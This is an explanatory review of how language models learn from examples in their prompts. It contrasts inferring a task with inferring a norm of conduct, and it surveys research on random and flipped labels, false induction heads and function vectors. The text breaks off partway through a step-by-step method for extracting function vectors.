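# Task Inference and Norm Inference in In-Context Learning

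## What examples in a prompt can tell a language model

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt is the text the model receives and uses to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples. The two completed lines are demonstrations, which are examples in the prompt that pair an input or request with a response.

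Demonstrations often support more than one inference about how to respond. Suppose a prompt contains three exchanges about cooking. The user asks how long to boil an egg, and the assistant answers, "Seven minutes. Set a timer." The user asks about leaving the butter out of a sauce, and the assistant answers, "Don't. It'll be thin." The user asks about reheating rice twice, and the assistant answers, "No. Bin it." Then the user asks when to visit Lisbon. The model could answer just as bluntly, or it could answer as chat assistants usually do, with some options and an offer of further help.

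Either continuation makes sense because the three answers support two conclusions. Perhaps cooking questions get curt answers here, or perhaps this assistant is blunt in general. The first reading is an example of task inference, which treats demonstrations as evidence of which mapping from inputs to outputs to apply to inputs of that kind. The second is an example of norm inference, which treats them as evidence of a standard of conduct for the responder that also governs requests unlike the ones shown. (A narrower sense of the word, the enforced norm, covers only rules that a community upholds by sanctioning those who break them.) Both readings predict the same answer to a fourth cooking question, but different answers to the question about Lisbon. The difference matters little when the conduct is bluntness, but it matters more when the examples show the assistant complying with requests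 it would normally refuse, as they could.

"Reading" and "inferring" are shorthand here for saying that the model's output probabilities shift as they would if it had drawn the conclusion in question.

Most theory of in-context learning deals with tasks. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that learning a task from a few examples is only a narrow part of in-context learning. They use the term for any case in which earlier text non-trivially improves the prediction of later text, including matching a verb to its subject, working out what a pronoun refers to, following instructions and adopting roles. In one of their examples, telling a model that a "masterful French translator" is about to translate a phrase, with no demonstrations, gave better translations than a simple prompt with a few worked examples. So a prompt can convey who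 is answering as well as what the task is. Developers have long used demonstrations to convey who is answering. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a 2021 method that turned a raw text predictor into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. This method makes sense only if the model is also helpful with requests that the fourteen conversations don't cover.

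### Other ways to get a blunt answer about Lisbon

A blunt answer about Lisbon would not establish norm inference, since at least three other processes could produce it.

Surface copying is the simplest explanation for why a model's answers resemble the examples in its prompt. If the example answers are short, open with a verdict and skip the pleasantries, a model that only continues visible patterns of wording will answer the same way on any subject, without representing a task or a standard of conduct.

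The prompt may also work as an implied instruction. The user supplied three blunt answers and so presumably wants another, and the model obliges. Its bluntness is then obedience and shows little about the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues apply this distinction to training. A model trained to slip insecure code into ordinary programming answers can turn hostile on unrelated subjects, but the effect goes away if the training requests ask for insecure code. Their explanation is that someone who writes bad code unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who writes it on request is following instructions. If prompts work as training does, conduct the user asked for should be weaker evidence of a norm.

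Role-play is harder to separate from norm inference. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe everything a dialogue system does as role-play. On their account, the model "generates a distribution of characters" and narrows it as the conversation goes on, without ever committing to one character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model "thinks of" an object. Regenerating the final reveal may produce a different object that is also consistent with every earlier answer. They take no position on whether the characters exist as explicit representations inside the model. Role-play in this broad sense is compatible with norm inference, which means something close to narrowing a distribution over characters with evidence. The competing explanation is knowing role-play, in which the model represents the gruff cook as a part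 in a scene, distinct from its ordinary persona, the character whose traits and values its responses normally express.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The theory that Xie and colleagues put forward makes the choice between readings precise. It begins with training text. A document tends to hang together: a short biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that predicts it well must in effect work out what sort of document it is. Xie and colleagues use the term latent concept for the unobserved thing that fixes the sort. In their mathematical model a document comes about in two steps, a random draw of a concept and then a random draw of the words, with the concept setting which words tend to follow which. (The words come from a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states that each emit a piece of text.)

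A prompt full of examples is strange text by this standard, since biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, if each example gives more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. They also trained small networks on an artificial corpus built in this way. The networks learned in context, and the latent concepts in the corpus were crucial to this ability.

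For a prompt x and a response y, the account gives

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x),

where the sum runs over all concepts c. The term p(y | c) is the probability of the response if concept c holds; it also depends on the question at the end of the prompt, which the shorthand leaves out. The term p(c | x) is the weight on c once the prompt is in view. By Bayes' rule that weight is proportional to p(c), the concept's probability before any evidence, multiplied by p(x | c), the probability that the concept gave to the prompt. Concepts that predicted the demonstrations well gain weight at the expense of the rest.

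The theory doesn't restrict the concept c to tasks. A Stanford AI Lab blog post that restates the theory in plain language allows a concept to combine many latent variables, such as one for syntax and another for meaning. So c can be a pair of a task and a norm. In "blunt about cooking", the task is to answer cooking questions curtly, and the norm is the usual courtesy about everything else. In "blunt assistant", the task is to answer questions in general, and the norm is bluntness.

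The pairs need not all have occurred in training. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) altered the responses in text-classification tasks to create a task that was very unlikely to exist in any training corpus. Meta's Llama 2 began near chance, but with more examples its largest version passed 80% accuracy. When they altered the prompts instead, the same model stayed at or below chance. They concluded that models select from combinations of known tasks, rather than choosing from a fixed list or learning a task from scratch.

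*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) offers a reason why a text predictor might have something like a norm among its concepts. People write the training text, and each of them is more consistent than the corpus as a whole. To predict what follows "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", a model needs some idea of what else a person who believes this would believe. Andreas tested this on a small scale with an encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type held one set of beliefs, another held a different set, and the third believed everything in both. A small network trained on 10,000 articles had no information about who wrote what, yet a simple classifier could recover the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. Setting that state by hand to the average for one type made the network produce that type's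 claims 89% of the time. The traits here are beliefs and the network is tiny, so the result makes norm inference plausible for large models but does not demonstrate it.

The same formula applies whether the examples are read as showing a task or a norm. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply it to personas, with the persona as c. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) relabels the persona in a persona experiment as a latent task and treats the persona's statements as samples from that task, and the mathematics does not change. A task therefore differs from a norm in the content of the concept, above all in what the concept predicts for requests unlike the examples.

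### The cooking prompt with numbers

Suppose that "blunt about cooking" starts with a weight of 0.7 and "blunt assistant" with 0.3, and that each concept gives a blunt answer to a cooking question with probability 0.9 (all numbers in this example are invented). Three blunt cooking answers then have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 under both concepts. The factor cancels, so the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and they would stay there after thirty more such answers.

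A single blunt answer about travel can raise the weight on "blunt assistant" in a way that no number of cooking answers could. "Blunt about cooking" gives the travel answer a probability of only 0.1, and "blunt assistant" gives it 0.9. The products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the weight on "blunt assistant" rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Weight on "blunt assistant" | Chance that the next travel answer is blunt |
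|---|---|---|
| Any number of blunt cooking answers | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| The same, plus one blunt travel answer | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus two blunt travel answers | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| The same, plus one courteous travel answer | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In the top row, a model that puts most of its weight on the narrow concept still gives a blunt travel answer about a third of the time. So if an experiment shows some spillover onto unlike questions, the model may still mostly favour the task reading.

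Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, show that under their assumptions the error from uncertainty about the task shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, at a rate set by the competing task hardest to distinguish from the true one. The result requires every pair of tasks to produce distinguishable examples. If the examples are all cooking answers, the two concepts here don't meet this requirement, and the rate drops to zero.

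*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) studied such ambiguity experimentally. Each sentence had two features, but only one decided the label. For example, a sentence about a duck in a canyon mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The study compared models with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until the examples show which feature matters and then labels every sentence correctly. The best model beat the human participants over twenty examples, but every model did much worse than the ideal learner. Real models may therefore need more than one travel answer to shift as far as the table suggests.

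The calculation takes the questions as given, which is a restriction. Xie and colleagues also treat the inputs as evidence, and Tong and colleagues give each task its own distribution of questions. If documents of the "blunt about cooking" sort contain little except cooking questions, a run of cooking questions favours that concept whatever the answers are like, and the question about Lisbon then counts against it. This sensitivity to the whole prompt also makes the theory compatible with the finding that examples with random labels can still help. In a conversation, though, the user picks the questions and the assistant only answers them, so it is reasonable to hold the questions fixed when studying the assistant's conduct.

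### What the formula leaves open

The formula relates prompts to probabilities but does not specify how a network computes those probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them through a series of layers. Within these layers, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads do very simple jobs. An induction head, for example, does pure surface copying by finding an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and raising the probability of whatever followed it.

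Very different arrangements of such parts could fit the same formula. A network might represent the weight on "blunt assistant" as a position along one direction in its activations, or it might not represent that weight at all and produce similar outputs through many small copying operations. Both could fit the behaviour equally well, so claims about what a model represents need evidence from its internal workings.

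The formula also may not describe behaviour exactly. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner that generates more data points itself and adds them to the prompt must, on average, make the same prediction as before, since it has learned nothing new. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three simple artificial problems. It held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their result is evidence against exact posterior probabilities like those in the table. It is weaker evidence against the qualitative claim that examples favour whichever concept predicted them better, which is the only claim the comparison of task and norm inference relies on.

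### Three tests

In a transfer test, the model is given a question unlike any of the demonstrations to see whether the demonstrated conduct carries over. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used the same design for pairs of tasks in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well, for instance positive film reviews under one label and negative restaurant reviews under the other. Then they tested both versions on cases where the rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions mostly went by sentiment. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the plain version tended to follow shallow cues such as shared words, while the version with further training on instructions followed the intended rule. Both versions saw equally ambiguous demonstrations,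 so the difference came from biases the models already had, which correspond to the 0.7 and 0.3 above. A transfer result for one model may therefore not hold for another.

Transfer alone is weak evidence that a model has inferred a norm. If the conduct is a style of wording, a model can carry it over to new requests by surface copying. Learned tasks can also transfer. Lampinen and colleagues note that a model which has learned a function over numbers can, in simple cases, apply it by analogy to quite different things. Transfer is stronger evidence when the conduct has to take a new form. Suppose the examples show an assistant giving short, blunt replies, and the user then asks for a detailed opinion of a poem. A model that has inferred a norm of bluntness should write several frank paragraphs, whereas one that is copying should give another reply of a few words.

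The interchangeability test checks whether different examples of the same conduct have the same effect. Suppose the final question is about cooking, and an experimenter replaces some of the blunt cooking answers in the prompt with blunt answers about tax. Under norm inference, the tax answers should work about as well, because a blunt assistant is equally likely to give either. Under task inference, they are evidence about how to answer tax questions, so each replacement weakens the effect on cooking questions. Even under norm inference, the effects may not be exactly equal, because a curt reply to a grieving user is stronger evidence of bluntness than a curt reply about eggs. The examples should also differ in wording, because otherwise a model that only copies them would pass the test too.

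The speaker test keeps the words the same but changes who says them. The three blunt answers appear either as the assistant's own earlier turns or in a web page by an irritable cook, which the user has pasted in. In the second case, the cook's manner is hardly evidence about the assistant. Both concepts predict the page equally well, so their weights should not change, and norm inference predicts a courteous answer about Lisbon. Task inference predicts a smaller difference between the two cases, because the mapping from cooking questions to curt answers is equally visible in both. Copying also predicts a smaller difference if the layout stays the same. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) starts from the same observation, that identical text can mean different things depending on the channel through which it reaches a model.

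The strength of an implied instruction would also depend on the speaker, since a user who writes the assistant's past turns hints at a wish more strongly than one who pastes in a page. To distinguish an implied instruction from norm inference, the prompt can have the user ask for gentler answers while the assistant stays blunt. A model that follows the user's wish, which is now explicit, will be courteous about Lisbon. Norm inference predicts a blunt answer, because bluntness despite such a request is stronger evidence about the assistant than bluntness without one. This test does not rule out knowing role-play, since a gruff character would also ignore the request. Detecting role-play takes a different measurement, such as asking a sincere question from outside the scene, or comparing the model's activations with those it has when the prompt openly announces a fiction.

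## Examples with wrong or random labels

Classification tasks are useful for comparing task inference and norm inference because an experimenter can change the labels in a prompt without changing the texts. For example, a prompt might contain two film reviews (real prompts would have more), "Warm, funny and over too soon" and "Two hours I won't get back", followed by a third for the model to label, "I left the cinema smiling". The labels on the first two can come in four versions.

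| Version | Label on "Warm, funny..." | Label on "Two hours..." | What the examples can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | The subject, the available labels and the usual mapping |
| Random | decided by coin toss | decided by coin toss | The subject and the available labels, but no mapping |
| Flipped | negative | positive | A mapping that contradicts what the words mean |
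| Abstract | A | B | A mapping that the label words give no help with |

When the labels are correct, a model that already associates cheerful reviews with the word "positive" can get the third review right without learning anything from the pairs. The other versions show how much the pairs contribute.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that correct labels contributed very little. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (six for the two largest models). Each prompt normally held sixteen examples with either correct or random labels, and a third condition had no examples. They used every model both to predict the label from the text and, in the "channel" method, to score the text given each possible label. Random labels lowered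 performance by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones, on average 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Even when every label was wrong, models in three comparisons retained 92%, 97% and 100% of the improvement that correctly labeled examples gave over no examples. However, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification.

Other features of the examples mattered more than whether the labels were correct. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they used random English words as labels, models that had to produce the label lost 5 to 16 points. So the examples mainly showed what sort of text to expect, which labels were available and how to lay out an answer. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the examples identified a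 familiar concept, "sentiment labelling", and the model had already learned the mapping from texts to labels in earlier training.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels. Across 17 datasets the slope was 0.309 in their own set-up, or about 31 points between all-wrong and all-correct labels. For single datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, for hate speech. The lowest slopes came from tasks that the models could barely do even with correct labels, so there was little accuracy to lose. The channel method, which Min and colleagues used for some of their main results, also lowered the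 slope.

Accuracy can miss an effect, since a model may still rank the right label first while becoming much less sure of it. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured probabilities in LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models, with prompts as long as the models allowed. Wherever correct examples beat guessing, random labels almost always made the probabilities worse. The largest Llama 2 model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. They also tested the models on a task that none could have seen in training, identifying which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. All but one of the models beat chance after seeing examples. Min and colleagues' finding therefore holds best for 2022 models given about sixteen examples and scored on accuracy.

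### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explained part of this disagreement by separating two abilities. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from the example texts and the available labels, and then answering from earlier training. It ignores which label goes with which text. If x is the new text, y its label and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the examples, then

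p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}),

so shuffling the labels among the example texts would leave the prediction unchanged. Task learning is picking up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. Both are forms of task inference, since both settle which mapping to apply.

Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition and abstract labels to measure learning. They also tested correct labels, the ordinary case, where both can help. The abstract labels were numbers, letters or symbols. Even these carry some meaning ("0" tends to suggest "negative"), so the experimenters drew a new assignment of labels to classes for every prompt. They also removed any wording that named the task. They tested models from the GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) families, each on 16 classification tasks.

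Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both, though small models gained almost nothing from extra examples. With sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, while the largest LLaMA model improved but still did worse with abstract labels. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters with sixteen examples, conditions in which models rely mostly on recognizing the task.

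The boundary between task recognition and task learning is not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle abstract labels by matching the pattern to something from its training, which would make task learning an advanced kind of recognition. However, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to different attention heads.

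Flipped labels bring the abilities into conflict. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in six two-way classification tasks, with sixteen examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed flipped examples perfectly would score close to 0%. A large OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The GPT-3 models fell only to chance, and small models in the other families hardly changed. Kossen and colleagues dispute the small-model result, since even the 7-billion-parameter models they tested partly followed flipped labels. But in their experiments, confidence in the flipped answers levelled off below the level reached with correct labels. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped only at first.

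Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM better at learning new mappings, but it strengthened the model's reliance on the usual meanings of words even more. The tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did better than PaLM with abstract labels. When labels were flipped, PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy on the original labels fell as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although that training contained none.

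The two abilities also seem to compete during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They counted competition whenever one ability improved and the other declined between two checkpoints, each by more than one percentage point. Every model showed some competition, and in some it occurred more than half the time. They defined its intensity as the loss in one ability relative to the gain in the other. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning (a correlation of −0.591). In the Pythia family, larger models showed competition earlier but less intensely, perhaps because they have room for both abilities. The correlation is weak evidence that competition causes poorer results, because it comes from a small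 set of models that also differ in size and training data. But when Wang and colleagues combined the checkpoint best at recognition with the one best at learning, a pair of small models beat a single model more than twice their combined size.

### Newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that flipped labels pull answers away from the usual mapping without fully replacing it. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. With eight correct examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly. With eight flipped examples, a quarter as many as Wei and colleagues used, it scored 47.4%, so just over half of its answers followed the flipped mapping. The paper emphasizes these accuracies less than a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate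 is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

Results vary with the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model struggled severely when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a puzzle that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the start. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested could learn flipped labels to some extent, including state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

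*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of written rules and examples by asking models to sort political texts into categories, then swapping the definitions so that one category's name appeared with another's definition. With definitions alone, Mistral 7B followed the swapped definitions for only 3% to 13% of documents, depending on the dataset. A second experiment added worked examples to the prompt. When these kept their original labels, Mistral scored about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for following the swapped definitions. Relabelling the same examples to match those definitions raised its score to between 0.49 and 0.70, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B changed in the same direction.

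This result suggests that examples do more than imply an instruction. If flipped labels only hinted at what the user wants, stating the new rule plainly should work at least as well, but it worked far worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the definitions were long and the smaller model may have been poor at using them. All these newer results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the largest current models may respond differently.

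### A swapped rule or an unreliable author

So far, this section has treated flipped labels as evidence about the task, in which "positive" now means negative. They could equally be evidence about whoever wrote the answers. An author who labels a favorable review "negative" may be careless, ill-informed or dishonest, and would probably get other things wrong too. Treating the labels this way would be norm inference, with inaccuracy as the norm.

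How consistently the labels are wrong affects which concept they favour. Suppose one concept is a rule that swaps the two labels and gives each flipped label a probability of 0.95, and another is a careless author who answers wrongly 70% of the time on any subject (both numbers are invented). Sixteen flipped labels in a row favour the swap over the careless author by (0.95 / 0.7)¹⁶, or about 130 to 1. They do not count against an author who always lies, because that author would also flip every label. Random labels favour the careless author over the swap, because the swap gives a low probability to the right answers among them. Kossen and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a capable model might identify the answers as random and imitate them.

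Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for signs inside models of how they process false examples. The study starts from an idea close to the norm reading, that a programmer who prompts a coding model with bad code tends to get more bad code back. They gave eleven models, the newest being Llama 2 7B, up to forty examples from 14 classification datasets. In the main condition, every label was consistently wrong; for instance, all sports stories were labeled "business" and all business stories "science". For GPT-J, the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong labels reached 28 points, compared with 15 for random labels and 12 when half the labels were correct.

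Halawi and colleagues then read a prediction at each layer with a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activations to words as though the network ended there. In the early layers, correct and false examples gave similar accuracy. The two then separated sharply at what they call a critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the separation came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. After that point, accuracy improved with correct examples and declined with false ones. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered accuracy with correct examples by only 1.5 points. Disabling just the attention heads in those later layers worked almost as well.

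*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found a similar late reversal in a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, when all eight examples in the prompt had the same wrong label. Logit lens accuracy was nearly 100% at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. Accuracy also fell over those later layers, to 49%, when the labels were balanced and correct, so not all of the decline comes from the wrong labels.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. Unlike ordinary induction heads, which match identical text, these attend to earlier examples of the same class and promote their labels. In a toy task where the examples put vegetables under "sport", one such head responded to "beet" by attending to the label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". The researchers ablated the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on the toy task, setting their outputs to zero.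 This closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and false examples, averaged over the 14 real datasets, while ablating five random heads had little effect. In the larger GPT-NeoX, however, disabling the late attention heads did not help.

### What the internal evidence can exclude

These findings rule out the possibility that the model ignores the labels, and they count against simple confusion. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J came to choose the specific wrong label assigned in the examples more often than the other labels. A merely unreliable author would have no reason to prefer that label. Following a swapped rule would produce this pattern, but so would copying. Two-class tasks such as classifying film reviews cannot provide this evidence because they have only one wrong label.

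The early correct answers are harder to interpret because several processes could produce them. The model may have the truth and then override it, much as a liar would. It may also be applying a swapped rule, which could require working out the ordinary label and then exchanging it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a similar two-step process in off-by-one addition, where examples such as "1 + 1 = 3" lead a model to compute the ordinary sum and then add one. The paper explicitly compares this process to what happens with false examples. A model playing a character in a knowing role-play could also need the true answer before giving a false one, so the order of the steps doesn't show which explanation is right.

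Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model simply learns a relabelling. They replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", again gave the model incorrect examples, and applied the logit lens. Stopping early gave better than chance accuracy with the real words but not with the letters. They concluded that it matters whether the labels are true or false. The result shows that the model doesn't treat "Positive" as a blank symbol. It is weaker evidence about whether a swap happens later, because "A" has no usual meaning for the early layers to favour.

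Copying remains a serious explanation for the older models in particular. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in which copying and applying a rule give different answers. Each prompt defines made-up endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many" and shows three of the four possible combinations, and the model must supply the fourth. It can build the missing form from the definitions or reuse an ending from the most similar example. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied form, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell between. Size did not determine the preference, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion applied the rule. Halawi and colleagues also tested that Pythia model, so some of the behaviour they describe may come from models that rely on copying. Training can also change how much a model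 relies on copying. Fine-tuning a small model on exercises that define labels and then use them raised its accuracy with made-up and swapped labels on datasets it had not seen.

Liu makes a stronger claim for copying. When the eight examples had a mix of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the correct word. Liu considers this incompatible with Bayesian accounts of in-context learning. However, a model that inferred a concept such as "the labels here are nonsense words" would produce the same result, so this experiment does not distinguish copying from task inference either.

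### A question about something else

The flipped-label experiments above all test the model on the same kind of question as the examples. A transfer test would follow the flipped film reviews with an unrelated question, such as the capital of Australia. A model that has inferred a swapped rule for reviews should still answer "Canberra", while one that has inferred that the author is unreliable should become more likely to answer "Sydney". False induction heads should not cause this change, because the prompt contains no earlier example of the same class for them to attend to.

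A model that copies labels from the prompt may answer "negative" to a question about capitals, so it is more useful to measure the probability of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" than whether the answer is correct. Prompts with the same reviews under correct and abstract labels would show how much of any change comes from a long run of reviews and how much from an unfamiliar mapping. The experiment should also include random labels, because they fit a careless author better than flipped ones do. If the effect is small, the experimenter can add a few wrong answers about chemistry before asking about capitals. Under norm inference, these should have a larger effect than more flipped reviews, as the blunt travel answer did in the cooking example.

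The closest existing result concerns truthfulness in general. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained and tested Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning the answer to one doesn't help with another. Before this training, an automatic judge rated 39% of Alpaca's answers as truthful. Training on truthful answers to other questions raised this to 74%, and training on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. The improvement extended to whole categories of question left out of training. Putting twenty truthful examples in the prompt also raised truthfulness substantially, but ten did not.

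This is evidence that a model can treat truthfulness as a property of the answerer that extends across subjects. It doesn't settle the question about flipped labels, because the untruthful condition changed the model's weights, while the prompt experiment used only truthful examples. "No" is also often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve by learning to say "no" more often.

Joshi and colleagues' explanation gives a reason to expect less transfer from flipped labels. They trained small networks on arithmetic written by invented authors, some mostly right and others mostly wrong. The networks generalized an author's reliability to new operations only if the training data contained a group of authors who were reliable across operations. In ordinary text, people who repeat one misconception often repeat others, but few people label a positive review "negative" out of general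 dishonesty. Examples of common misconceptions should therefore cause errors on unrelated questions more readily than flipped labels do. Bigelow and colleagues' finding that models need many more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona is consistent with that difference.

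## The attention heads that carry a demonstrated task

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, full: empty, early:", a capable model continues with "late". The prompt contains neither that word nor an instruction to give opposites, so the model has to infer the rule from the three pairs. The result has to reach the activations at the final colon, because the model computes its next word from them.

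Each layer of a transformer adds something to these activations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last position as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}.

Here h_{ℓ−1} stands for the activations that layer ℓ receives, m_ℓ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time, and a_{ℓj} is the output of attention head j. Only the heads move information between positions, so the three pairs can affect the answer only through them. An experimenter can look for the responsible heads by changing a head's output and measuring the effect on the answer.

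### Induction heads

Induction heads were an early candidate. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens (the words or word pieces that a model reads). An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score as the next-token prediction (copying). Because the sequence is random, the head cannot rely on phrases memorized in training.

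The usual mechanism takes two heads in different layers. For example, when a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also holds the information that "Mrs" came before. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" attends to that position and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, but it makes the wrong token more likely when the text doesn't repeat itself. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had developed induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

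Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same narrow window. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th. One-layer models cannot chain two heads, and they showed the rise only after the researchers altered the design so that a single head could match on the preceding token. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large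 models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

At the final colon of the antonym prompt, a literal induction head finds the three earlier colons and attends to "cold", "short" and "empty", which are all wrong answers. Some heads match more loosely, which helps in certain tasks. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head met the strict definition of an induction head and also matched words in a sentence to their French and German translations. Another head worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the combination of word types. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. This looser matching is enough when the right number is already in the prompt, but the antonym prompt has no suitable answer to copy for "early".

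### How to extract a function vector

Todd and colleagues began with a crude test. They averaged GPT-J's activations at the end of many antonym prompts, then added the average to the activations for a single word with no examples before it. At layer 12 this made the model give the opposite of the word 24.3% of the time, so something in the average encoded the task. They then searched for the heads that had put it there:

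1. Run the model on intact antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "hot: empty, tall: cold, full: short, early:". The words and the layout stay the same, but the pairs no longer follow a rule.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt again, replacing one head's output with its average from the intact prompts.
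4. Record how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.
5. Repeat this for every head and over many tasks, then take the heads with the highest average recovery and add together their average outputs on antonym prompts.

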